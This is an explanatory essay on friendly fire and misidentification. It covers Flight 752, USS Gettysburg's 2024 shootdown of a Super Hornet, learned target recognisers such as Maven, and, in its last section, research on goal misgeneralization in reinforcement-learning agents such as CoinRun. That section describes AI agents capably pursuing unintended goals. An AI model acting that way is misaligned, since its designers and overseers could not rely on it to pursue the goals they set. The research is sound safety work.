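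The final report from Iran's Civil Aviation Organization, published in March 2021, traced the mistake to a mobile launcher that had recently been moved. The launcher's radar measures directions relative to the vehicle, so after a move the crew must tell the system which way is north. According to the report, the crew failed to do this correctly, and the directions on its screen were wrong by about 107 degrees. An aircraft at a bearing of 135 degrees (south-east) would then have appeared at 242 degrees (west-south-west).

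An airliner has no military IFF to identify it as a friend. A crew can recognise it partly by its route, but a rotated screen shows that route in the wrong direction, so a jet climbing out of the airport appears to come from somewhere with no airport.

But the rotation doesn't change distance, height or speed, so flight 752 would still have appeared to be climbing at an airliner's speed. The commander of the Guards' aerospace force said the operator had taken it for a cruise missile. Misalignment can explain why the operator didn't connect the track with a departing flight, but it doesn't explain well why a climbing object looked like a cruise missile.

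The operator also reported the target to his command centre, but the Iranian report found that the message didn't get through. The rules forbade him to fire without permission, but he fired anyway, and fired a second missile about 30 seconds later. Many Canadian citizens and residents died, and Canada's Transportation Safety Board objected that the report did not explain the underlying reasons for the launch in detail or give evidence for them. The misalignment is therefore an official finding, but it rests mainly on the account of the state whose forces fired.

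### A cruiser that had been away from its carrier

Much more is public about the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down a US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024 and nearly hit a second. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025 with heavy redactions. It runs to 152 pages, according to Air Force Times.

The cruiser was part of the strike group of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which consists of the carrier, its aircraft and the ships that protect it. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) states that Gettysburg was the group's air and missile defence commander. Its crew therefore needed to know where the carrier's aircraft were and when they would return.

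It had little practice at this. The group had planned to train together at sea for ten days before it deployed, but a shortage of supply tankers cut this to two, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). A strike group official told the investigators that two days left no time to find out what didn't work and try something else. Once deployed, the cruiser and the carrier spent nearly 60 percent of their time at sea apart. Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It reached the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the carrier launched its first strikes on the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships for more than a year.

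Business Insider reports that early in the deployment, the Navy had also found "significant degradation" in the system that lets Gettysburg share a common picture with other units. The problems affected how the ship tracked and identified aircraft and coordinated weapons with other ships.

One way the ship could recognise friendly aircraft was through Link 16, a radio network that ships and aircraft use to exchange data automatically. Each aircraft on the network regularly broadcasts its position and identity without being asked. The link had been getting noticeably worse for weeks, and the ship lost it repeatedly.

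The IFF was even worse, with several intermittent faults that investigators list in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The display sometimes showed old IFF information or failed to show replies in Mode 5, the current encrypted mode. It also sometimes failed to match replies with tracks from the network that combines radar data from several ships. Sailors had noticed many of these faults, but the ship did not properly report them up the chain of command.

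### The night of 21 December

The problems that night began in the planning. The carrier's air wing prepared an air-defence briefing, but the air and missile defence commander never fully approved it, and it did not reach every unit involved. Gettysburg took no part in planning the strikes. According to The Aviationist, investigators found that members of the ship's watch team did not understand when the strikes would happen, how the aircraft would leave and return, or how the enemy might respond.

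The carrier launched its aircraft at around 5 p.m. GMT. Link 16 went down at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9 p.m. Meanwhile, the Houthis retaliated with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew had expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change had surprised him, and he called his superiors to object. He knew that the night's flying had departed from the plan, though he couldn't work out from this where each jet was.

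When the attack seemed to be over, the jets received orders to return to the carrier. Several things then went wrong at about the same time. The watch changed in Gettysburg's combat information center, the room from which the crew runs the ship's weapons. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. Because the ship's helicopter was landing, the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the missiles were fired. An E-2D Hawkeye radar plane should have helped fill the gap, but its own radar had a fault.

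Two Super Hornets were still returning, one of them a tanker that had just refuelled the other. But some radio messages about the returning aircraft went unanswered, and people on Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. Both jets appeared on Gettysburg's screens as "unknown", and the watch team concluded that they were anti-ship cruise missiles.

The jets' movements would have done little to correct this mistake, because an aircraft returning to its carrier flies towards the ships, as an anti-ship cruise missile does. The Phalanx gun in 1996 could not distinguish a jet from the target it was towing by motion. The cruiser's crew had a similar problem, but other information could have resolved it.

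At 11:25 p.m. GMT, already 22 December in the Red Sea, Gettysburg fired the first of two SM-2 missiles. The tanker's two aviators saw it rise and assumed it was aimed at a drone. It turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then the second missile heading towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two plane-lengths behind them and fell into the sea.

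It isn't certain why the second missile missed. The aviators' account suggests they outran it, but AP reports that the ship stopped it shortly before impact. Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft without firing at it. All the aviators survived.

### When a friend's signal fails silently

Gettysburg's watch team took the jets for missiles largely by elimination. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote about the shootdown in February 2025, before the Navy released its findings. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he said that while the group was under attack, its ships had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". This rule is only as safe as the system that identifies friends. A crew that knows the system has failed can look for other evidence, but if it fails without warning, each friend it misses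 looks like an enemy.

The size of the effect depends on *m*, the share of friendly aircraft that the ship's equipment fails to mark as friendly. A missile never gets a friendly mark, so a missing mark multiplies by 1/*m* the odds that a contact is a missile rather than a friendly aircraft.

Suppose that 20 friendly jets approach the ship for every missile. If the equipment misses one friendly jet in 100, an unmarked contact is five times as likely to be a missile as a jet. If the equipment is faulty and misses half the friendly jets, an unmarked contact is ten times as likely to be a jet. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a crew that doesn't know its equipment is faulty will be confident that an unmarked contact is a missile, and will usually be wrong.

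These numbers are invented, but the crew really was mistaken about its equipment. The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and the IFF were working, along with distractions on watch.

The belief that all the aircraft had landed made matters worse, because it removed the 20 friendly jets from the calculation. If the crew thought a missile was 20 times as likely as a friend, then even knowing that the IFF missed half of all friends would have left odds of 40 to 1 in favour of a missile. Telling the new watch about the IFF fault might not have been enough by itself. It could still have helped indirectly if it had led someone to ask how the crew knew that the sky was empty, since a screen with no friendly marks is good evidence that everyone has landed only if the marks are reliable.

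An intermittent fault is particularly hard to notice because the display still marks most friendly aircraft correctly and so seems to be working. If all the friendly marks vanished at once, somebody would suspect the equipment. The location of a fault also affects how many aircraft it can hide. The Tornado's IFF fault in 2003 could hide only that jet, whereas a fault on Gettysburg could hide any friendly aircraft that approached. This may be why the ship targeted three.

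Having several ways to recognise a friend guards against the failure of one only if they work independently, and Eyer argues that IFF and Link 16 on Gettysburg did not. He writes that the same program, the part of Aegis that handles command and decisions, sometimes held up Link 16 position reports, Mode 5 replies and reports from the equipment that recognises an aircraft's radar emissions. If he is right, a single software fault could suppress all three, and the lack of a friendly sign from any of them was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The agreement between two Patriot radars in 2003 was misleading for a similar reason.

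Eyer relied on unnamed sources, so his account needs some caution. The investigation supports part of it, listing faults in the IFF and in the Link 16 position reports among the ship's deficiencies. A Navy officer later told reporters that the IFF problem involved software and affected other ships as well as the cruisers. Neither the investigation nor the officer confirmed that all three kinds of message got stuck in the same place.

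He also describes a last safeguard. Before launch, the ship automatically sends a Mode 5 query, and the weapon system will not fire at an aircraft that gives a valid reply. But if a friendly aircraft's reply doesn't arrive, which is when the crew most needs the safeguard, the system still allows the launch. Engineers could instead require positive evidence that the target is an enemy, as American fighter pilots did in the 1991 Gulf War. But a cruise missile sends no signal that identifies its side, and a ship that waited for such evidence might not survive. A simpler precaution is to test the equipment regularly against an aircraft known to be friendly, such as the ship's own helicopter. That would not catch every intermittent fault, but it would give the crew some idea of *m*.

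### The evidence that did not reach the captain

Some people and equipment in the strike group could provide evidence that the aircraft were friendly. The Washington Times quotes the investigators as finding "multiple data points" that should have shown this to the watch team. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that they also concluded that watch teams across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown.

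Eyer gives examples, again from his own sources. At least one operator on Gettysburg received a friendly reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter. When the radar detected the jet again, someone labelled it a hostile missile. After a gap in radar coverage, a crew can fail to connect an object with what they had already learned about it. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. On the carrier, someone announced over the air-defence radio circuit that the aircraft was friendly but did not repeat it forcefully enough for others to notice.

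The Navy calls the missing behaviour "forceful backup", which means speaking up, and insisting if necessary, when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. This is harder for people who rarely work together. A sailor who has trained with the carrier's staff for months knows whom to call and how certain their answers are likely to be, but Gettysburg had spent most of the previous weeks away from the carrier.

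Stopping the attack also took too long. At 11:25 p.m., the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that the cruiser had labelled a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the carrier group's battle watch captain, the officer overseeing the fight for the admiral, gave no order to cease fire or break off an engagement for almost five minutes. The War Zone reports that people did call for a cease-fire, but that others ignored or didn't hear them. Both accounts can be true, since a pilot or sailor can call for a cease-fire without the officer in charge ordering one.

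The first missile was already in the air when the alarm was raised, so the five minutes did not cause the first shootdown. The cruiser fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26, so only an order that reached it within about a minute could have prevented the second launch. The investigators still concluded that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped that shot, according to Task & Purpose. For the rest of the five minutes, the main danger was to the third aircraft, which the cruiser was also tracking as a target.

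### How far the captain was to blame

The investigators put most of the blame on the captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes their conclusion that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. They also accepted that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had limited his options. He had a poor grasp of the situation, and his team could not help him regain a clear one.

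The investigators found the captain's decision unreasonable, even though his equipment and his crew both gave him the wrong picture, because he was capable of understanding and reducing the problems with the faulty equipment and the poorly prepared watch. He had commanded Gettysburg since February 2023, and the IFF and Link 16 had been failing for weeks. On this view, his mistake began long before the missile launch, when he let the ship go on relying on systems that he should have known were unsound. This is a fairer criticism than saying he should have realized in the last minute that the symbols were wrong. How fair it is depends on what his crew had told him about the faults, and the ship's reporting was poor.

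Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote when he approved the investigation that he too had failed to assess the group's accumulated risk. He added that an accurate assessment would have encouraged more questioning and better backup. The investigators found fault with people throughout the chain of command, partly for relying too much on the ship's technology. They also thought that physical and psychological factors may have impaired the watch team.

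The short public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), contains little about equipment. It lists a lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion, but doesn't mention the IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, although it also describes the IFF and radar faults. Eyer had predicted that the Navy would concentrate on the captain and leave wider problems alone. The full investigation doesn't match his prediction, because it describes the technical faults at length and a fleet commander accepts part of the responsibility, but a reader who saw only the summary might think he was right.

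Hodges handed over command on 30 January 2025, at the end of what The Washington Times describes as a standard two-year tour. Some accounts say the Navy relieved him, which can suggest a dismissal. The Navy has said it took action against people involved but has refused to say what action or against whom. The aviators had complained of a lack of accountability, and some of their accounts had appeared on social media long before the investigation was released.

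Officials told The War Zone that the Navy spent more than $55 million after the incident correcting faults in Aegis. The Navy had found that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. The manufacturers were correcting the software, but in December 2025 an officer still described this as work in progress. The organisation that trains surface crews for combat had also begun 15 initiatives. These measures address both the system and its crews, but the official statements include no test results showing whether an operator can now tell when the friendly marks are unreliable.

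Automated identification contributed to the shootdown, but not in the same way as it did to the loss of the Tornado. Patriot's computer wrongly labeled the Tornado a missile, whereas Gettysburg's equipment failed to show the jets as friendly and the watch team itself labeled them missiles. A stricter definition of a missile in the software would not have protected the Super Hornets, because people had guessed at the identification the equipment failed to provide.

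### The losses of 2026

Three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, early in the American war with Iran. US Central Command said at the time that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during Iranian attacks and that all six aviators had ejected safely. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) still listed them as friendly-fire losses in December. "Air defences" can mean anything from a missile battery to a fighter on patrol, so the statement does not show how anyone identified the jets. By early December, no published investigation had explained the identification.

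New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* discusses whether the software of Kuwait's American-made Patriot batteries could have been responsible. It says that an F-15 looks very different from a ballistic missile on military sensors, and that it is unclear why the software would confuse them. The Hornet's loss in 2003 is a reason not to rule this out, since Patriot screens then showed a ballistic missile where there was only a jet, but one battery's failure 23 years earlier is not evidence that it happened again. Only an investigation could establish whether Patriot fired at all, and whether AI or any other automated identification played a part.

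Even less is known about the F-16 that went down on 4 December 2026 near the Strait of Hormuz, off the coast of Oman. The pilot ejected and was rescued, reportedly by an uncrewed boat. Two days later, Central Command said that a preliminary assessment attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) describes this as the military's first public explanation. Central Command said the situation was changing quickly, after Iran's Revolutionary Guards had launched several drones and missiles at merchant ships and American forces.

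The wording does not make clear what the other aircraft did. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes Central Command as saying that the pilot "conducted an emergency ejection". This does not establish that a missile hit the jet, and Slayton notes that this was unclear. Officials have not said how the other crew identified the F-16, what their display showed, or whether its IFF was working. A full investigation is under way, and it is not yet known whether automated identification contributed.

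Frank reports that the same incident prompted the Pentagon to change its term. "Friendly fire" describes whose side the victim was on, while "incorrect targeting" describes a kind of mistake, so the two terms don't cover the same events. Flight 752 was incorrect targeting but not friendly fire. In 1991, by contrast, the frigate Jarrett's gun hit the battleship Missouri without ever selecting it as a target.

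The new term also doesn't distinguish a wrong identification from a correct one followed by an error in aiming or guidance. Investigators need to know which occurred, because better IFF can prevent only the first. If official records also use "incorrect targeting" for attacks on civilians and neutrals, researchers will have to read the individual cases to count the victims who were on the attacker's own side.

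## Learned target recognition tested in changed conditions

Unlike Phalanx and Patriot, a learned recogniser gets its targeting rule from labelled pictures or radar returns. The usual warning about how this can go wrong is an old story in which the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network gets every test picture right, but does no better than chance on a new set of photographs. Someone then notices that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the others in sunshine, so the network has learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

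The neural net tank failure probably never happened. The essayist Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions of the story and found no first-hand report. The versions disagree about the decade, the country, whose tanks they were, and whether the network relied on clouds, shadows or badly developed film. The earliest in print is a 1992 paper by the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus left that word out when he retold the story in a book the same year. The blogger jefftk, in *Detecting Tanks*, separately traced the story to the same paper. This ruled out a widely used set of military images as a possible origin, because the story was older.

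The most likely origin is a question from an audience member. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about 50 years earlier, on a network that could detect tanks. He had suggested to the speakers that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern thinks the speakers were probably Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, who worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. If so, Fredkin's suggestion may well have been wrong, because their project had already looked at ways to remove differences in overall brightness. According to Kanal, the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

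There are better examples of the same problem. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, described a friend's machine that could tell chorales by Bach from chorales by music students. Minsky noticed that the notes in one bottom corner of the page differed between the two sets, so a machine could separate them without examining the rest of the music. Gwern also cites a 2011 experiment by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros. A program that had learned to recognise cars from one collection of photographs scored 57 percent on that collection and 36 percent on another, a large drop but far from the total failure in the tank story.

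### How a recogniser learns the wrong cue

During training, the network gives each labelled image a score for every class, such as "tank" or "truck". The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly so that the right class would score higher, and repeats this many times over all the images. A single algorithm for Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for finding objects in images, might need 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book about Maven.

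This procedure doesn't specify which part of the picture is the tank. Suppose that 95 percent of the tanks in the collection stand on sand and 95 percent of the trucks stand on grass. A network that uses only the ground to classify them will be right 95 percent of the time. Developers normally hold back some images for a final test, but if those come from the same collection, the network will score 95 percent on them too. In a country where everything stands on grass, it would classify every tank as a truck.

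The season can mislead a recogniser in the same way, since snow changes the ground and covers parts of the vehicle. The angle of view matters even more for radar. In a radar image, a vehicle appears as bright points where its metal surfaces and corners reflect the pulse. If the vehicle turns or the aircraft flies higher, some points vanish and others appear. Yet the standard public test, a 1990s collection of radar images of military vehicles called MSTAR, usually involves training on images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal and testing on images taken at 15 degrees. The best recognisers get nearly all the test images right, but this shows only that they can handle a two-degree change in that angle.

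The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) describes the target recognition of the 1980s and 1990s as brittle when weather, lighting or terrain changed. Gwern argues that modern networks are less likely to be fooled by something as simple as brightness. Developers now routinely brighten, darken, crop and flip training images so that these differences stop being useful clues. They can also cover part of an image to see whether the network's answer changes. In one check, hiding the sky did not affect a network's recognition of a tank, but hiding the treads did.

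These precautions work best against changes that people have anticipated and can imitate. A photograph is easy to darken, but cropping can't turn a side view of a missile launcher into a view from above. The Air Force had a similar problem in 1994, when its pilots' training pictures of Black Hawks showed the helicopters only from the ground.

### Why a stranger gets a familiar name

A recogniser with three classes has to divide everything it sees among those three. It usually converts its scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the scores, the probability of the first class is

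exp(*s*₁) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + exp(*s*₃)]

The three probabilities always add up to 100 percent, even if the object belongs to none of the classes. Here is an invented example for a recogniser that knows only tanks, trucks and missile launchers:

| Object in the picture | Tank score | Truck score | Launcher score | Probability of "tank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in the open | 9 | 5 | 4 | 98% |
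| Tank half hidden by trees | 4 | 2 | 1 | 84% |
| Combine harvester | 3 | 0 | −1 | 94% |

The harvester has the lowest tank score of the three, but its truck and launcher scores are even lower. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the recogniser reports a 94 percent chance that the harvester is a tank. It gives a lower probability for the real tank among the trees. An operator who ignored everything below 90 percent would miss the hidden tank and might attack the harvester.

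Developers can add an "unknown" option. A simple version outputs "unknown" when the highest raw score before softmax is below a set limit. With a limit of 3.5, the recogniser would reject the harvester and accept both tanks. But another unfamiliar object, such as an inflatable decoy, might score 6. Raising the limit to 7 would reject both the decoy and the half-hidden tank.

How much this matters depends on how many unfamiliar vehicles there are. Suppose an area contains 50 tanks and 950 vehicles of kinds the recogniser was not trained on, all of which it would otherwise label as tanks. A setting that rejects 90 percent of the unfamiliar vehicles and 10 percent of the tanks leaves 45 real tanks and 95 other vehicles labelled "tank". A stricter setting that rejects 99 percent of the unfamiliar vehicles and 40 percent of the tanks leaves 30 real tanks and about ten others. The label is then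 much more reliable, but 20 tanks go unreported.

Developers can also detect unfamiliar objects in other ways. They can add a fourth class, "other", and train it on harvesters, buses and whatever else they can collect, though this gives less protection against things they didn't collect. They can measure how far a new image is from the training images in the network's internal representation. Or they can train several networks and treat disagreement as a warning. This fails if all the networks learned the same misleading cue from the same pictures, much as two Patriot radars could show the same false missile.

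An "unknown" label also protects friendly forces only if people treat it as a reason to find out more. The two Super Hornets appeared as "unknown" on Gettysburg's screens in 2024, and the watch team decided they were missiles.

### The Air Force's confident recogniser

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a recent test of an experimental recogniser, in remarks first reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The recogniser performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

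He was more worried about its confidence. The recogniser "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". An operator who believed this would expect about ten mistakes in every 100 identifications and would get 75. A rule for passing uncertain cases to a person would have helped little, because the recogniser reported little uncertainty.

This test may well be evidence that a change of angle can ruin a recogniser, as people often say, but the sensor and the number of missiles changed too, and Simpson didn't say how much each mattered. He also didn't give the number of images or an accuracy figure for the original conditions. Simpson was describing a test, but Military Times later described the 25 percent as accuracy "in real conditions", which makes the result sound like a failure in combat.

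He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that this kind of brittleness arises when the data contain too much from one viewpoint and too little from others. A driverless-car company can send out more cars to photograph pedestrians, but an air force can't easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side. Developers therefore increasingly generate artificial images from the real ones. These images could fill in missing angles, but only if the simulation reproduces what the sensor would have detected, and the developers have few real images to check it against.

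### Maven in snow and jungle

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to search drone video for objects. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources on one map and lets people check the labels its AI assigns, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains. The programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, so much of what the public knows about its accuracy comes from Manson's reporting and interviews.

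The most quoted figures come from Bloomberg in 2024. Nordot reports them as follows: soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent in snow. Military Times puts Maven's lower figure below 30 percent and applies it to bad weather and poor visibility generally.

Some of Maven's drop in snow may have come from pictures that were harder to read rather than from unfamiliar conditions. Soldiers would presumably also do worse in snow, but there is no figure for that, so the two causes can't be separated. The figures also seem to measure only how often Maven recognised real tanks. They don't show how often it mistook something else for a tank, which is the error that matters most to a farmer on a harvester or a friendly crew in a truck.

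The trouble may have arisen because Maven's software was not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022, as Manson told Jon Bateman in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, says Maven's training data had come mainly from the American war in Afghanistan. The Americans collected new satellite images, including pictures of the long Russian column heading for Kyiv, and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight.

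Retraining seems to have helped. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that by May 2022 an American Army corps was frequently using Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine, with a record of 267 in one day. That figure counts possible targets passed on after people had been involved, so it doesn't measure the software's accuracy. In 2021 and 2022 the programme also narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

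Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a recogniser in a new environment will give confident wrong answers that neither the operator nor the system can flag in real time. Its own example partly contradicts this, because people in Ukraine noticed that Maven was performing badly and arranged new training. But they had good reason to expect problems, since Ukraine in winter obviously looked nothing like Afghanistan. A subtler change, such as a new kind of camouflage net, might go unnoticed for much longer. An enemy can also make such changes deliberately and repeatedly.

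Manson's *Point, click, destroy* reports that models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models may have learned to rely on the background, or people may just be harder to see against jungle. Developers could distinguish these explanations by pasting the same figures onto both backgrounds, or by measuring how much human analysts' scores fall on the same footage.

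Russian tanks with their turrets blown off also confused the software. Whether it should call such a wreck a tank depends on who is using it. An analyst counting Russian losses wants it to, but a gunner choosing targets does not. In the training images, nearly every tank may have been one worth attacking, but that isn't true on a battlefield full of wrecks.

Long after Maven went into use in Ukraine, it was still producing ten false detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to the same review. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections. If the area held 50 Russian vehicles and Maven found all of them, about one detection in 21 would be right, and people would have to reject the rest. Kraus quotes an officer who described approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That would be alarming if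 he was working from the raw detections, but he may have been looking at a list that other people or software had already filtered. Finding out would require the records of one day's work.

### The state of the technology in 2025 and 2026

Automatic target recognition is harder on a drone than in a data centre that searches satellite pictures, because a drone has less computing power, a moving camera and sometimes no link to a person who could check the result. Manson told Bateman that it had not been successful on the drones the Pentagon was developing for a possible war with China. Developers had trained Maven's algorithms on a very large set of images of Chinese ships. In a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in summer 2025, the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer.

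Some of the obstacles had little to do with recognition. The algorithms arrived late, were difficult to install on different companies' drones, and competed with software that the companies preferred. But Manson explains in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that on small boats, sea spray on the lens could make the algorithm lose track of a ship. This change would be trivial to a sailor, who would wipe the lens.

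The Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times all said they leave the final decision to strike to a human operator. One of them, Aero Center, said it does so to protect civilians. The operator then has a chance to catch a mistake if the video link holds and the picture is clear enough.

It is hard to say whether American target-recognition systems have become reliable enough to need less checking. In a June 2025 analysis for CSIS, a Washington research institute, which The Republic of Agora (2025) reposted, Carol Kuntz wrote that the Pentagon did not appear to be developing the tools it needed to assess the accuracy of military AI systematically, let alone predict it. Prediction matters more for a new battlefield, because a commander needs to know how a system will perform in conditions that differ from those of the test.

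Without such a prediction, one option is to limit where the weapon may operate. People in the American military have told Manson that recognition errors would matter less in a stretch of sea that civilian ships had had time to leave. An algorithm might then only need to detect that something was there. This is sensible because almost any ship in the area would be hostile. But it identifies targets by elimination, so it fails if a fishing boat stays behind or a friendly ship enters. Manson notes that the Americans would have to be especially careful about their own vessels.

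### A T-72 can belong to either side

A recogniser that works in snow, jungle and spray could still cause attacks on its own side, because it learns to identify an object's type, not which side is using it. This matters little for a Chinese destroyer in the Pacific, but the Defense Science Board's warning about F-16s and Mirages on both sides also applies to many vehicles in Ukraine. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both went to war in 2022 with Soviet-designed equipment, including T-72 tanks, and each has since used vehicles captured from the other.

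Suppose 70 Russian and 30 Ukrainian T-72s are operating in the same area, and a Ukrainian drone's recogniser finds 60 percent of all T-72s. On average, it will pick out 42 Russian tanks and 18 Ukrainian ones. If developers improve it until it finds every T-72, it will pick out all 70 Russian tanks and all 30 Ukrainian ones. Friendly tanks will still make up 30 percent of its targets, but more of them will be in danger.

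Soldiers in Ukraine use markings to try to tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones. Russian crews painted letters such as Z and V on theirs, and Ukrainian crews have used white crosses. A recogniser trained on these marks might do very well on last month's pictures. But mud can cover a mark, a new unit may use a different one, and the enemy can copy it. A painted letter would be a much less stable proxy for allegiance than turret shape is for tank type.

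A vehicle's position can be better evidence of whose it is than its appearance. In early 2022, an analyst who saw a long line of tanks on the road towards Kyiv could tell which side they belonged to from where they were going. A recogniser given only a close-up of one tank would lack that information. Forces can supply it by combining the recogniser's answer with a map of the front line and position reports from their own vehicles. The weapon then depends on those reports being complete and on time, as Gettysburg depended on Link 16. Position also helps least where the two armies are mixed together.

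### No friendly-fire case traced to a learned recogniser

As of early December 2026, no published investigation has traced a friendly-fire incident to a learned recogniser. The evidence that a recogniser could cause one comes from tests and from reports about systems such as Maven, where people usually decide what to attack.

Some people in the Maven programme believe it would reduce friendly fire. One of them, who had witnessed such an incident in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot", because it could have recognised patterns that people missed. "The machine can't be worse than a human," he said. The tank figures are a counterexample, since Maven did worse than the soldiers, but he could still be right about some situations. In a case described in *Point, click, destroy*, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone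 strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second.

Software that never gets tired or distracted could save lives in this way. But noticing a person is easier than knowing whose side they are on. The story also doesn't show how many rocks and trees Maven would have marked as people during the same mission. According to the review, it had marked trees as people in Afghanistan in 2018.

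The absence of a confirmed case is only modestly reassuring. Militaries keep many details secret, and a mistake that begins with an algorithm may be recorded as the decision of whoever approved the strike. Learned recognisers are also harder to investigate. The RAF's board could examine Patriot's written criteria, but to judge a recogniser, investigators would need the exact version of its weights, the images it received and preferably its training data. If engineers had retrained it overnight, as they did in Ukraine, the version that made the mistake might already have been replaced. Manson told Hendrix that supporters of Maven expect it to improve accountability because it tags every piece of data. The tags would help investigators reconstruct what the operator saw, but they would still have to run the old version on altered images to find out what caused the mistake.

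## 2021 to 2026: experiments in which trained agents pursue the wrong goal

Developers can find out which cue an image recogniser relies on by altering the images it is given. Researchers test trained agents in much the same way, by changing one feature of the environment and seeing where the agent goes. They can learn more from an agent's route than from a recogniser's label, because an agent that gets past several obstacles has kept its skills even if it ends up in the wrong place.

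### How the failure got its own name

Researchers used to treat all poor performance in new conditions as the same kind of failure. A robot that got stuck in an unfamiliar building and one that walked easily to the wrong room would both have scored badly. Langosco and colleagues trace concern about the second kind of failure to public discussions in 2016. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguished in 2018 between "benign" failures, in which an agent no longer acts capably, and "malign" ones, in which it capably pursues something unintended. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and others drew a similar distinction, though they were mainly concerned with a special case, in which the trained model itself searches for ways to reach an objective that it represents internally.

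These arguments had no experiments behind them until 2021, when Langosco and colleagues published the first demonstrations of what they called "objective robustness failure". They later adopted Rohin Shah's term "goal misgeneralization", partly to avoid confusion with a badly specified reward. An agent with a badly specified reward scores well by doing something its designers didn't want, while an agent that misgeneralizes scores badly even though the reward was correct.

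The distinction matters because fixing one failure can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of how the world works and a learned estimate of how good each outcome would be. A better model of the world usually makes the agent more competent in new settings, but if the estimate is biased towards the wrong outcomes, a better model only helps the agent reach them.

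### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to play it from the pixels on the screen, using reinforcement learning, which makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that lead to reward. The only reward was ten points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to a random place that the agent could reach.

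The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

The researchers measured loss of skill as the share of ordinary levels in which the agent died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralization as the share of altered levels in which it missed the coin and reached the end. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it, so they also worked out how often that would happen if the coin were invisible.

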